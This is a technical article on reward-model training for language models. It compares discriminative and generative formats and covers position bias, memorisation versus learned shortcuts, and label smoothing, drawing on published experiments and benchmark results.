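The first baseline for any remedy should be a plain model with a tuned learning rate and number of passes. In Xie and colleagues' tests, neither the batch penalty nor label smoothing beat that baseline. If the tuned model still falls short, the tests on held-out and altered pairs can show which remedy is worth trying.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy to try | Main risk |
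|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | The model reproduces deliberately flipped labels | Iterative data smoothing, or the text loss | Smoothing can weaken correct labels that contradict a shortcut |
| Unbounded margins | Rescaling the scores removes the rise in held-out loss | Rescaling itself, a penalty on margins, or rating gaps as targets | The ranking may not improve |
| Damaged features | A fixed network does better on other sources but worse on the training source | The text loss | Style shortcuts can remain |
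| Shortcuts | Accuracy drops when style or wording changes | Reweighted pairs, or a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently | The model may lose accuracy elsewhere |

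## Turning comparisons into a text-prediction task

These remedies all keep the discriminative model. The alternative, generative training, starts by rewriting each preference pair as text.

### Writing each pair as two texts

The egg pair becomes two training texts:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer A if the first response is better, B if the second is | The same |
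| Question | How long should I boil an egg? | The same |
| Response A | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one | Boil it until it is done |
| Response B | Boil it until it is done | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one |
| Label token | A | B |

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write one instruction for the whole dataset. The example in *GRAM* tells the model to judge quality, relevance and clarity. Other wordings work too, but each permitted answer should be a single token.

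2. Put the instruction, the question and both responses in one text that stops where the verdict belongs. Two long responses may exceed the length limit. If the software then cuts off the end of the text, only the second response suffers, so it is safer to drop the pair.

3. Make a copy with the responses in the opposite order, and flip the label. After a correct swap, exactly half the labels are A, so the model gains nothing by always answering A.

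4. Train on the label token alone. If the loss also covered 400 tokens of response text, the one label would have little influence on each update.

5. Test the trained model on held-out pairs in both orders.

Developers swap the order of responses in different ways. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes-or-no question, whether one response is better than the other, and puts both orders of a pair in the same batch. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels A and B and swaps the order in randomly chosen pairs, which keeps the dataset at its original size. *GRAM* describes swapping for scoring and for an earlier training stage without labels, but not for training on preferences, so a developer following it should add that step. Covering every order soon becomes impractical as the number of responses in one text grows. *RMGAP* (2026),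 a benchmark for reward models, includes a format that ranks four responses at once. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so the benchmark shuffles them at random.

The training settings resemble those for discriminative models. These three papers use starting learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001 and batch sizes of 128 or 256. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on 700,000 pairs and found that one pass over the data worked best, so the generative format doesn't remove the need to limit passes.

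### Checking for position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the text. According to Xu and colleagues, reward models that start from pretrained weights often have a strong position bias.

A developer can measure the bias on a single pair by comparing the log-odds of A, log[P(A) / P(B)], in the two orders. Suppose the model gives the seven-minute answer a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The log-odds of A are then 1.39 in the first order and −0.41 in the second, where A is the other answer. Half the difference, 0.90, is the model's preference for the seven-minute answer. Half the sum, 0.49, is its bias towards whichever answer comes first. Without the bias, the model would give the seven-minute answer a probability of about 0.71 in both orders.

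A bias of 0.49 can reverse a verdict only if the model's preference is weaker than 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. Position bias therefore does the most harm on close pairs.

The simplest check is how often the model answers A across a whole test set. If every pair appears in both orders, it should answer A about half the time. This check can miss a model that favours the first position on some questions and the second on others. The developer should also count the pairs on which the model picks the same position in both orders, because at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

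Swapping the training texts doesn't guarantee a balanced model. Xu and colleagues trained on both orders and added a penalty for inconsistency:

penalty = 0.1 × [P(yes | one order) − P(no | opposite order)]².

For the probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 above, the penalty is only 0.004, while the ordinary loss averages 0.37 over the two texts. The researchers kept the penalty small to leave some difference between the positions. On held-out pairs from the training source, the model was almost equally accurate in both orders. On prompts from another source, its accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, a gap that testing only on the training source would have missed.

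### Why a noisier task might help

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the generative format to its harder training task. They describe the pairwise ranking loss as a strong signal that a capable language model can satisfy simply by mapping each input and response to a score, so the model overfits easily. Generative training has a similar aim but uses what they call "much noisier samples", because the model has to process an instruction and two responses in the same sequence. They think this variety makes the task harder and pushes the model to generalise.

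They offer this as an interpretation of a preliminary comparison between the two formats. That comparison changed the input, output layer and scoring method together, so it can't show which change made the difference.

Part of the explanation can't be right, because the instruction has the same words in every training text and so adds length but no variety. The second response varies between texts, but how much variety it adds depends on the dataset. If each input has only one pair, a response always appears with the same other response, and swapping the two changes only their order.

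### The same loss on a different quantity

The strength of the signal can't explain the gap either, because the two losses are the same function. A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and the loss on a text with the label A splits exactly into two parts:

−log P(A) = −log σ(z_A − z_B) − log[P(A) + P(B)],

where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two label tokens. If the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.15 and all other tokens 0.25, the loss is 0.51, of which 0.22 comes from the first part and 0.29 from the second. The second part only teaches the model to answer with one of the two permitted words. It shrinks towards zero once the model has learned the format.

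The first part is the pairwise ranking loss with z_A − z_B in place of the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes ordinary reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Generative training is also logistic regression, but on a difference of logits.

The output layers are also more alike than they look. A word-prediction layer stores a list of weights for each token, and a logit is the product of that list with the vector h that summarises the text. The two gaps are therefore

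discriminative: u · [h(input, preferred) − h(input, rejected)]

generative: (w_A − w_B) · h(instruction, input, both responses).

Both models multiply one list of weights by one vector, but the weights in u start out random, whereas those in w_A − w_B come from the pretrained layer. Any difference in what the trained models learn must come from the input, the starting weights or the method of scoring.

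### Nine responses to one question

The noise explanation is most plausible when each input has many responses. Suppose a labeller ranks nine answers to the egg question. There are 9 × 8 = 72 ways to choose a first and a second answer, so the ranking yields 72 generative training texts. Each answer appears in 16 of them, paired with each of the other eight once in each position.

| | Discriminative | Generative |
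|---|---|---|
| Different texts | 9 | 72 |
| Texts containing a given answer | 1 | 16 |
| Answers the model reads to cover every text once | 9 | 144 |

In the discriminative format, the best answer always follows the same question and appears alone. The model therefore gives it the same vector each time until an update changes the weights, and can use any peculiarity of that vector to memorize that the answer wins. In the generative format, the final vector is different for each of the 16 texts.

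The model's representation of the response itself varies less, because most language models process text from left to right and represent each token using only the text before it. In the eight texts where the best answer comes first, the text before it is identical, so the model represents the answer the same way each time. The representation varies only in the other eight, where a different competing answer comes first each time.

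### What noise in the input does

Christopher Bishop gave the classical result on such variety in 1995, in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. He showed that adding small random noise to a model's inputs has roughly the same average effect as penalising the model for being sensitive to its inputs. For a linear model with a squared loss, this is exact:

average of [w · (v + noise) − target]² = (w · v − target)² + s² × |w|²,

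where v is the clean input and s² is the variance of the noise in each entry, which has a mean of zero. The last term is a penalty on large weights.

If only some entries are noisy, the penalty applies only to their weights. Take again a pair whose difference vector has a shared entry for specificity and a private entry for a detail of its own. Both entries equal 1, and the target for the margin is 1. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 0.5. Now let the private entry alternate between 3 and −1, so that its average is still 1. The loss becomes

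(w_shared + w_private − 1)² + 4 × w_private²,

which is lowest when the shared weight is 1 and the private weight is 0. On an unseen pair with the shared entry but not the private one, the margin rises from 0.5 to 1. The noise has made the private detail unreliable, so training moves its weight to the feature that holds across texts.

Varied opponents could work in the same way, but only on features that change with the opponent or the position. The best answer wins every time, and all 16 texts that contain it include the phrase "soft yolk", so a model can lower its loss on all 16 by recognising the phrase. More generally, nine stored scores, one for each answer, are enough to predict all 72 labels. Varied opponents discourage a model from memorising particular combinations of answers much more than from memorising the answers themselves.

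The model could also memorise whole texts. The 72 texts are the same in every pass, unlike Bishop's noise, which changes every time an example appears. A network with billions of weights can store a label for each text. Repeating each answer 16 times in one pass could encourage memorisation, as the shuffled pairs did in InstructGPT.

### Pairing responses from different questions

A developer can disrupt the link between an answer and winning by making the same answer lose in other comparisons. Liu and colleagues did this by adding four responses, taken from two other randomly chosen questions, to each question's own two. The six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight pairs, a response to the question is compared with one from another question and labeled the winner, on the assumption that even the rejected response is better than an answer to a different question.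 In the remaining six, both responses come from other questions, and the pair counts as a tie with a target probability of 0.5.

Under this scheme, the seven-minute answer wins when the question is about eggs but loses to a poor on-topic answer when the question is about tax. The phrase "soft yolk" no longer predicts the winner by itself, so the model has to use the question.

The added pairs raised the RewardBench average of a two-response generative model by 3.5 points, mostly through harder chat questions, although accuracy on mathematics and code fell by four points. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective. The gain can't be attributed to noise alone, because the enlarged dataset had 2.4 million examples instead of 700,000, which meant more than three times as many updates, and the new labels directly taught the model to prefer responses that address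 the question.

Liu and colleagues also showed that the plain two-response format doesn't prevent a reward model from learning shortcuts. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to randomly chosen test responses and had each reward model pick the best response from a set. The plain model picked responses with the phrase more often than the model trained on the extra pairs. Because they didn't train a discriminative model, the result doesn't show which format is more vulnerable to shortcuts.

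### Noisy inputs and wrong labels

In the noise explanation, the context around a response varies but the labels stay correct. This is different from having wrong labels, which the model can memorise as exceptions.

Swapping the order doesn't correct a wrong label, because the flipped copy repeats the mistake. If the labeller of the nine egg answers accidentally puts the best one last, all eight of that answer's comparisons are wrong, and so are 16 of the 72 texts. These errors are consistent, so the model can fit them by memorising one very low score for that answer. Adding random wrong labels would therefore be a poor substitute for comparing each answer with a varied set of others. It would limit the model's confidence, but it would also create more exceptions to memorise.

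### Other possible explanations

A generative model starts with a pretrained output layer whose weights already fit the vectors the network produces. Training may therefore disturb the network's useful features less than it would with a randomly initialized scoring layer. The success of Yang and colleagues' text loss makes this plausible.

Razin and colleagues tested the pretrained layer without a second response, using a model that scores a single response by the probability of "Yes". Training raises the probability of "Yes" for preferred responses and of "No" for rejected ones. In the simple test with statements and paraphrased replies, this model ranked every paraphrase correctly, as did the scoring-layer model. On real preference data, it was also more robust to rewording than an implicit model. Keeping the pretrained layer and adding an instruction gave results similar to those of a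 scoring layer, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But no model could have beaten the scoring layer on the simple test, and the loss was different too. It trains the model to answer "No" for every rejected response, even a good one that lost to a better one.

Language models are trained on many reviews, corrections and arguments about which answer is right. Instructing a model to compare two responses may let it use what it learned from that text, while a scoring layer alone gives it no information about the task.

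The evidence so far is mixed, but two studies found that training improved generative judges. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to judge which of two messages written by an AI agent handled private information better. The models matched the human verdict, which could be a tie, on 43% to 52% of test pairs before training and 77% to 83% after training on 1,150 pairs in both orders. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which examines preferences between stories, found clear improvement from training with or without written reasoning. Prompting alone therefore doesn't explain the performance of trained judges.

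A low score before training doesn't rule out useful knowledge, though. The large gain from only 1,150 pairs in *PrivacyAlign* suggests that the models already had relevant features that training could connect to the verdict. But those models also wrote a short line of reasoning and were trained with reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to training on a label token. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a judge to write critiques failed when it started from an ordinary chat model but succeeded with a related model that had learned to reason before answering. That result also concerns written judgements, so it may not carry over either.

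A model that reads two responses together can check one against the other. If one answer about cooking an egg gives seven minutes and the other seventeen, the model can focus on that difference. Xu and colleagues argue that judging which response is better is easier than placing each on an absolute scale, and less likely to fail when the data change.

A two-response model can represent everything a Bradley-Terry model can and other patterns too, and Liu and colleagues credit its better results to this flexibility. That is hard to reconcile with the noise explanation, in which the generative format helps by making the training data harder to fit, because greater flexibility would normally make memorisation easier. Both explanations could still hold if the format makes useful comparisons easy to learn and individual texts hard to memorise.

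Generative models often judge each test pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the verdicts cancels some of their errors. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, averaging accounted for about a third of the generative model's advantage over a discriminative one on familiar data, and for more than half on prompts from another source. Both figures measure the gain over the mean accuracy of the two orders used separately. Yang and colleagues found that averaging separately trained discriminative models also improves them, so a comparison is uneven if it uses averaging for only one type of model.

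### Separating the explanations

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) comes close to the right experiment. It starts from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compares a Bradley-Terry model, a generative model, an untrained judge and PairRM, a type of reward model that reads both responses together. Comparing the Bradley-Terry model with PairRM could show what joint reading adds. However, the paper's generative scores are majority votes over 32 sampled answers, a form of averaging that could account for part of any advantage the generative model shows.

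A cleaner experiment would start with an ordinary discriminative model and an ordinary two-response generative model, then change one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier samples | Put a randomly chosen, unrelated response before the one that the discriminative model scores, with a new choice each time | The discriminative model generalises better, although it has nothing useful to compare |
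| Pretrained output layer | Give the two-response model a new output layer with random weights | The generative advantage shrinks |
| Existing judging ability | Replace the instruction with neutral text of the same length, and A and B with arbitrary words | The generative advantage shrinks |
| Direct comparison | Keep the word-prediction layer and an instruction, but score each response alone by the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No", and train with the pairwise ranking loss | The generative advantage shrinks, and random extra text doesn't restore it |
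| Averaging two orders | Score each test pair in one randomly chosen order | The generative advantage shrinks |

The first four changes each need a new model, so there are six models to train, including the two ordinary ones. The fifth needs only a second round of scoring. All six models should use the same pairs and starting model, and each needs its own tuned learning rate and several runs. Some explanations may overlap. If a pretrained output layer helps only when the instruction makes sense, removing either one would remove the whole benefit, so testing those two changes together would also be worthwhile.

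Accuracy on new sources would show which format generalises better, but not whether memorisation is the reason. To find out, the developer can repeat the flipped-label test, flipping the labels before making the swapped copies, and compare how many false labels each model reproduces after every pass. If the noise explanation is right, the two-response model will reproduce fewer of them at the same held-out accuracy.

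## What the side-by-side experiments show

Wang and colleagues compared the two formats by training both on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They started from the same two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights. They trained each reward model for one pass over the data, or about 1,560 updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 256 pairs. They then measured accuracy on unseen Unified-Feedback pairs and on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

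They also trained versions with some weights fixed, and a discriminative version with Yang and colleagues' text loss.

| Starting model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 8B | Discriminative, fixed features | 66.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| 8B | Discriminative, text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| 8B | Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
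| 8B | Generative, fixed embeddings | 65.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| 3B | Discriminative | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B | Discriminative, fixed features | 63.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| 3B | Discriminative, text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| 3B | Generative | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| 3B | Generative, fixed embeddings | 63.7% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

At both sizes, the plain discriminative model did better on its own source and the plain generative model did better on both outside tests.

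### Which gaps are larger than chance

The Unified-Feedback test has 1,000 pairs, so the discriminative model leads by 25 pairs at 8B and 30 at 3B. If the two models disagree on 200 pairs, the difference has a standard error of about 14 pairs. Each lead is around two standard errors, which is borderline. The discriminative model is ahead at both sizes, which makes a real lead more likely, but the training runs also add noise. Malik and colleagues found that two runs with identical settings can differ by about a point, and Wang and colleagues give only one figure for each model.

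RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so the standard error of the difference is a little over one point. The generative leads of 5.9 and 6.0 points are far too large to be chance. The leads on HHH-Alignment are smaller, 4.3 points at 8B and 1.1 at 3B. That test has only a few hundred pairs, so the 1.1-point lead is weak evidence of a difference.

The RewardBench score averages four categories, and the generative model led in all of them. At 8B its lead ranged from 4.7 points on safety to 7.9 on ordinary chat, and at 3B from 1.3 on ordinary chat to 10.0 on reasoning. The reasoning category includes the mathematical pairs in which only the correct solution puts its answer in a box, so some of those 10 points may reflect how the box affects each model's judgments, but this can't explain the leads in chat and safety.

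### Two reasons to discount the six points

To rank a test pair, Wang and colleagues used each response as the reference for the other and averaged the generative model's probabilities over both orders. The generative model scored every pair twice, while the discriminative model scored each response once. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this averaging accounted for more than half of the generative model's advantage on prompts from another source. If it accounted for the same share here, the generative format itself would add less than three points on RewardBench. The averaging presumably helped on Unified-Feedback too, so with a single order the generative model would probably trail there by more than 2.5 points.

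The discriminative baseline may also be weak. Both formats used the same learning rate, although the best rate for one need not suit the other. Yang and colleagues, who also used 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, trained a plain discriminative model from Gemma 2B that ranked 72.1% of held-out pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues' discriminative model started from a language model four times as large but ranked only 69.3% correctly. The two groups may have drawn different training and test pairs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect the larger model to do better. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap on RewardBench, or widened it by fitting the source data more closely.

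### Remedies that helped one model and hurt the other

At 8B, the text loss raised the discriminative model's accuracy by more than three points on all three tests. The resulting model beat the plain generative one by 5.9 points on Unified-Feedback but trailed it by 2.6 on RewardBench and 0.6 on HHH-Alignment. It would be the better choice for a developer whose users ask questions like those in the training data, and it needs no reference response.

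At 3B, adding the text loss lowered accuracy on all three tests, by 2.7, 1.6 and 3.7 points. Model size alone doesn't explain the drop well, because Yang and colleagues saw consistent gains with the smaller Gemma 2B. The text loss may have been too strong or too weak for this model. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the benefit depends on the model, so developers have reason to test the text loss on the one they intend to use.

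The versions with fixed weights can't be compared across the two formats, because the researchers fixed different parts of each model. In the discriminative model, they fixed the language model's features and trained only the nonlinear components. In the generative model, they fixed only the embeddings, the table that gives each token its first vector, and trained everything else. Each version can still be compared with the plain model in the same format. Fixing the embeddings raised the generative model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points at 8B and lowered it by 2.0 at 3B.

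The discriminative version with fixed features roughly tests the overfitting explanation, because it has much less capacity to store 400,000 individual labels. If memorisation caused most of the six-point gap on RewardBench, fixing the features should have closed a good part of it. Instead, the gap narrowed by only 0.8 points at 8B and grew by 2.3 at 3B. The test is rough because fixing the features also limits what the model can usefully learn. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell by 2.7 points at 8B and 5.3 at 3B.

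### Shortcuts fit the results better than memorisation

Wang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the pairwise loss causes overfitting in the strict sense, because the discriminative model did at least as well as the generative model on unseen pairs from its own training source. The paper reports no training accuracy and no results from earlier in training, so readers cannot tell whether either model had memorised its training pairs. In discussing their main results, Wang and colleagues reject the idea that the pattern reflects overfitting in the discriminative models rather than better generalisation by their own.

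The discriminative model more likely learned shortcuts that work in Unified-Feedback but not in RewardBench. Some of these shortcuts may not be errors. If the judges who labelled Unified-Feedback liked thorough answers and RewardBench gives more weight to correctness, a model that learned the judges' preferences well would lose points on RewardBench.

Another possible explanation is that training changed the generative model less. It began with a working output layer and an instruction it could already follow, and after one pass it agreed with the Unified-Feedback labels less often than the discriminative model did. Its better performance elsewhere could come from judgement the Llama model had before preference training. An untrained Llama judge in the same table would have helped settle this, but the only untrained judges in it are OpenAI's models, whose RewardBench averages range from 64.5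 for GPT-3.5 to 86.0 for GPT-4.

A developer can check this by saving both models at regular intervals and comparing versions with the same held-out accuracy on the training source. Suppose an early version of the discriminative model also scores 66.8% on Unified-Feedback. If it scores close to 80% on RewardBench, the final gap comes from how closely each model fits the training source, and stopping training earlier would close it. If it scores 73%, the format matters even when both models fit the source equally well.

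### One response at a time

Razin and colleagues report the training accuracy that is missing from *GRAM*, though for a much smaller experiment. They trained their discriminative models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five passes. By the end, the models ranked more than 99.3% of the training pairs correctly but only 75.2% of held-out pairs. They must therefore have got nearly a quarter of the training pairs right by learning something that didn't carry over to new pairs. This is clear memorisation, but we can't tell whether it made the ranking worse because Razin and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy after the first pass.

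An appendix to the same paper gives detailed results for the generative model that scores a single response by the probability of "Yes". Because this model processes one response at a time and doesn't average over two orderings, its results help separate the effect of the output layer from the effect of processing two responses together. The table compares its average accuracy with that of the discriminative models, across six language models with three runs each.

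| Training source | Test pairs | Discriminative | Generative, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% |

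After training on UltraFeedback, the generative model trailed the discriminative models by 3.8 points on data from the same source, a somewhat larger gap than in *GRAM*. It showed no gain elsewhere. The two types of model tied on reworded responses overall, but the discriminative models did 2.0 points better on paraphrases and slightly worse on the French and Spanish translations.

The results after training on mathematics are mixed. The generative model did 7 points worse on mathematics pairs from another dataset, RewardBench, but a discriminative model that favours boxed answers could score well on those pairs without checking the mathematics. The generative model did better on chat and code, partly because the discriminative models scored close to chance. On ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, for example, the discriminative models scored 48.7% and the generative model scored 54.0%.

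Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a single accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three points. Averaging over 18 trained models doesn't remove this error, because all of them are tested on the same 200 pairs. Even the 3.8-point gap corresponds to fewer than eight pairs.

Still, combining an instruction with an output layer that already predicts words did not reproduce the consistent advantage on outside data seen in *GRAM*. The generative models in *GRAM* also read both responses together and averaged the results from both orders, which more likely explains their lead. This inference is weaker because Wang and colleagues used 200 times as many pairs and the single-response model was trained with a different loss.

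### When the generative model reasons first

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on a related task, value modeling. A value model reads a partly written solution and estimates the chance that the language model writing it will reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning can use these estimates to identify which steps helped. The discriminative version returns a number directly. The generative version writes out its reasoning, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10.

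The researchers held constant the language model that wrote the solutions. They estimated the true chance of success by letting it finish each partial solution several times, and measured the squared error of the predictions. All training problems came from DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection.

| Test problems | Difference from training | Discriminative error | Generative error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
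| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, general science | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The percentage reduction in error was larger on all three unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one, although it was slightly smaller on the fourth dataset than on the third. The largest absolute reduction was on the easier mathematics. Errors are hard to compare across datasets. For example, the discriminative model had a lower error on the hard AIME problems than on its own training source, probably because the language model fails most AIME problems, so a low estimate is nearly always about right.

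The generative model also ranked candidates more accurately. It picked the better of two possible next steps 71.1% of the time, against 60.4% for the discriminative model. With eight candidates, where guessing would give 12.5%, the figures were 33.2% and 20.4%.

Neither model used the pairwise loss. The discriminative model minimised squared error, which is lowest at a finite prediction, and the generative model trained with reinforcement learning on a reward based on squared error. A discriminative model can therefore fall behind on unfamiliar data even when its loss doesn't keep widening margins. Unlike in *GRAM*, the generative model also did better on familiar problems, so it seems better at the task overall, not just less overfitted.

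Shan and colleagues attribute the generative models' advantage to extra computation. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, runs a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Some value functions probably need more sequential steps than that, and a model that writes intermediate reasoning gets extra steps with every token. If so, enlarging a discriminative model should help very little. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, ten times at each size. The discriminative models' error hardly changed with size and varied widely between runs, while the generative models' error fell steadily with size and varied much less.

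This explanation can't account for the plain generative results in *GRAM*, because a model that immediately answers A or B uses a single pass, just as a discriminative model does.

The value-model comparison also gave the generative model extra help. Its training began with reasoning examples written by GPT-5, and its instructions stated the size and average success rate of the language model under evaluation. In a separate test, removing those hints raised the error from 0.051 to 0.058, a difference of about half the generative model's advantage on familiar problems. But existing ability alone was clearly not enough, since GPT-5 with the same hints and no training had an error of 0.129, about twice that of the trained discriminative model.

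Written reasoning also complicates the comparison in *RRC*. Wang and colleagues trained both formats from the 3-billion-weight Llama model on HelpSteer3's 40,500 preference examples, again for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which varies answer style, and on JudgeBench, which uses difficult pairs to test AI judges. The generative model was clearly more accurate on both, but most of its lead disappeared when the models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

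Each HelpSteer3 example comes with feedback and a comparison of the two responses, both written by people. The generative model learned to produce this text before its verdict, while the discriminative model was trained only on which response won. This gave the generative model much more information about every pair, although Wang and colleagues describe withholding the text from the discriminative model as a way to keep the comparison fair. A closer match for *GRAM* would be a generative model trained on the label token alone. The ranking comparison also has no held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, so it can't show whether the discriminative model overfitted.

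RM-Bench could still help show whether the models use style as a shortcut, because the worse answer in its Hard pairs has the richer style. If the generative model's lead were concentrated in those pairs, that would suggest it relies less on style. If its lead were similar on Normal pairs, where the styles match, that would suggest it judges content better.

### Data can matter more than format

A discriminative model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a public leaderboard, with an average of 84.1 in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results for *RewardBench 2*. The table compares it with two generative judges and two other discriminative models of the same size. The Factuality column measures whether a model spots false statements, and the Focus column measures whether it spots answers that miss the question. The average also covers three other categories.

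| Reward model | Format | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion weights | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative, prompted | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 73.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Discriminative | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 90.7 |

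This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The models differ in size and training data, and Gemini is a general chatbot that received only instructions. Malik and colleagues asked each generative model to choose the best of four responses and, in a separate test, to rate each response on its own, then reported whichever method worked better. The Skywork model still beat them on average. Gemini's large lead in mathematics fits the idea that written reasoning helps most when a judge has to check a calculation. Since the table dates from 2025, newer models may have changed the order.

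The ranking rules out a strong version of the case against the pairwise loss, because it shows that a model scoring one response at a time can generalise well enough to lead a benchmark made mostly of previously unreleased questions.

The three 8-billion-parameter models in the table share a format and a Llama 3.1 base, yet their scores differ by as much as 11 points, so the difference must come from their data or training settings. Malik and colleagues' own training runs are cleaner evidence that data alone can affect the score. With the same starting model and settings, two passes over the Skywork pairs gave a score 3.2 points higher than two passes over the much larger Tulu dataset.

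Generative models are also sensitive to training data. In the *GRAM* comparison, the plain generative model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 80.0 on RewardBench. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative judge built on the same base but trained on different data, averaged 89.0. This 9-point difference is larger than the 6-point difference between formats.

Better data could reduce both memorisation and shortcuts. Accurate labels leave the model fewer exceptions to memorise, and varied examples make it harder for any one shortcut to predict the label across the whole dataset. Neither effect depends on the training format, which suggests that a developer with a narrow or noisy dataset should improve it before changing the format. If the data can't be improved and users will ask unfamiliar questions, the results from *GRAM* are a reason to train a generative model alongside a well-tuned discriminative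 one.

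## Adding unlabelled responses, label smoothing and written reasoning

*GRAM* uses the plain generative model only as a baseline. Its main model is trained first on responses without labels, then on labelled data with the labels softened. With both additions, the RewardBench average of the 8-billion-weight model rose from 80.0 to 85.1. In later papers, the model also writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

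### Learning to write both responses

Wang and colleagues begin by training the language model to write two responses to each input, one after the other, with no sign of which is better. The loss is

loss = −log P(first response | input) − log P(second response | input, first response).

For the egg pair, the model learns to predict "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" from the question, and then "Boil it until it is done" from the question and the first answer. The order of the answers has no meaning, so a developer can swap them to get more varied texts. The second stage is the usual training on label tokens. Each stage makes one pass over its data, with a learning rate of 0.00002 in the first and 0.00001 in the second.

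This could limit overfitting because the first stage has a target for every word but no preference labels to memorise. The model can adapt to the responses before training on any labels. Wang and colleagues also expect the model to learn how two answers to the same question relate, since it has to predict the second given the first.

Removing the first stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while leaving out only the second response lowered it by 1.9. A model that learned to write one response, much as in ordinary instruction training, therefore kept about half the benefit. Wang and colleagues also tested a model trained with the first stage but without preference labels, and they describe its performance as comparable. This suggests the Llama model could already judge responses fairly well before preference training.

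The first stage also helped on familiar kinds of data, raising the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on unseen Unified-Feedback pairs from 66.7% to 70.6%. Less overfitting could explain this gain, but so could familiarity with the dataset, because the "unlabelled" pairs were Unified-Feedback pairs with their labels removed.

More unlabelled pairs generally helped, with the largest gain between none and 200,000. More labelled data in the second stage also helped, bringing the RewardBench average to 91.6.

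### Adapting to a new task with few labels

A model already trained to compare responses should need fewer labels for a new task. Wang and colleagues trained their finished model further on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, and it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000 pairs. Comparing 3,000 with 92,000 overstates the reduction in labels, because the first model had also learned from 400,000 general preference labels. Some of those probably concerned the same task, since the general data included summaries.

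Another test used no general preference labels. Each model in it learned from 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, and only the first stage differed.

| Pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries included | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Data close to the target task helped most, but unrelated pairs still added 11 points. The model with no first stage did little better than chance, which looks more like too little training than overfitting. Two passes over 5,000 pairs would be only about 39 updates if the batches held 256 pairs, as in the main experiment.

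### How label smoothing stops the margins growing

With hard labels, neither format gives the training loss a lowest point once the model fits every pair. Label smoothing creates one. Let d be the logit of the labelled answer minus the logit of the other, and let ε be the smoothing factor, the share of probability that the target gives to the other answer. The loss on one pair is

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

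Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + ε × d.

The first term is the pairwise ranking loss on the logit gap, and the second is a charge for widening that gap. The slope is ε − (1 − σ(d)), which is zero when σ(d) = 1 − ε, so the lowest loss is at

d = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

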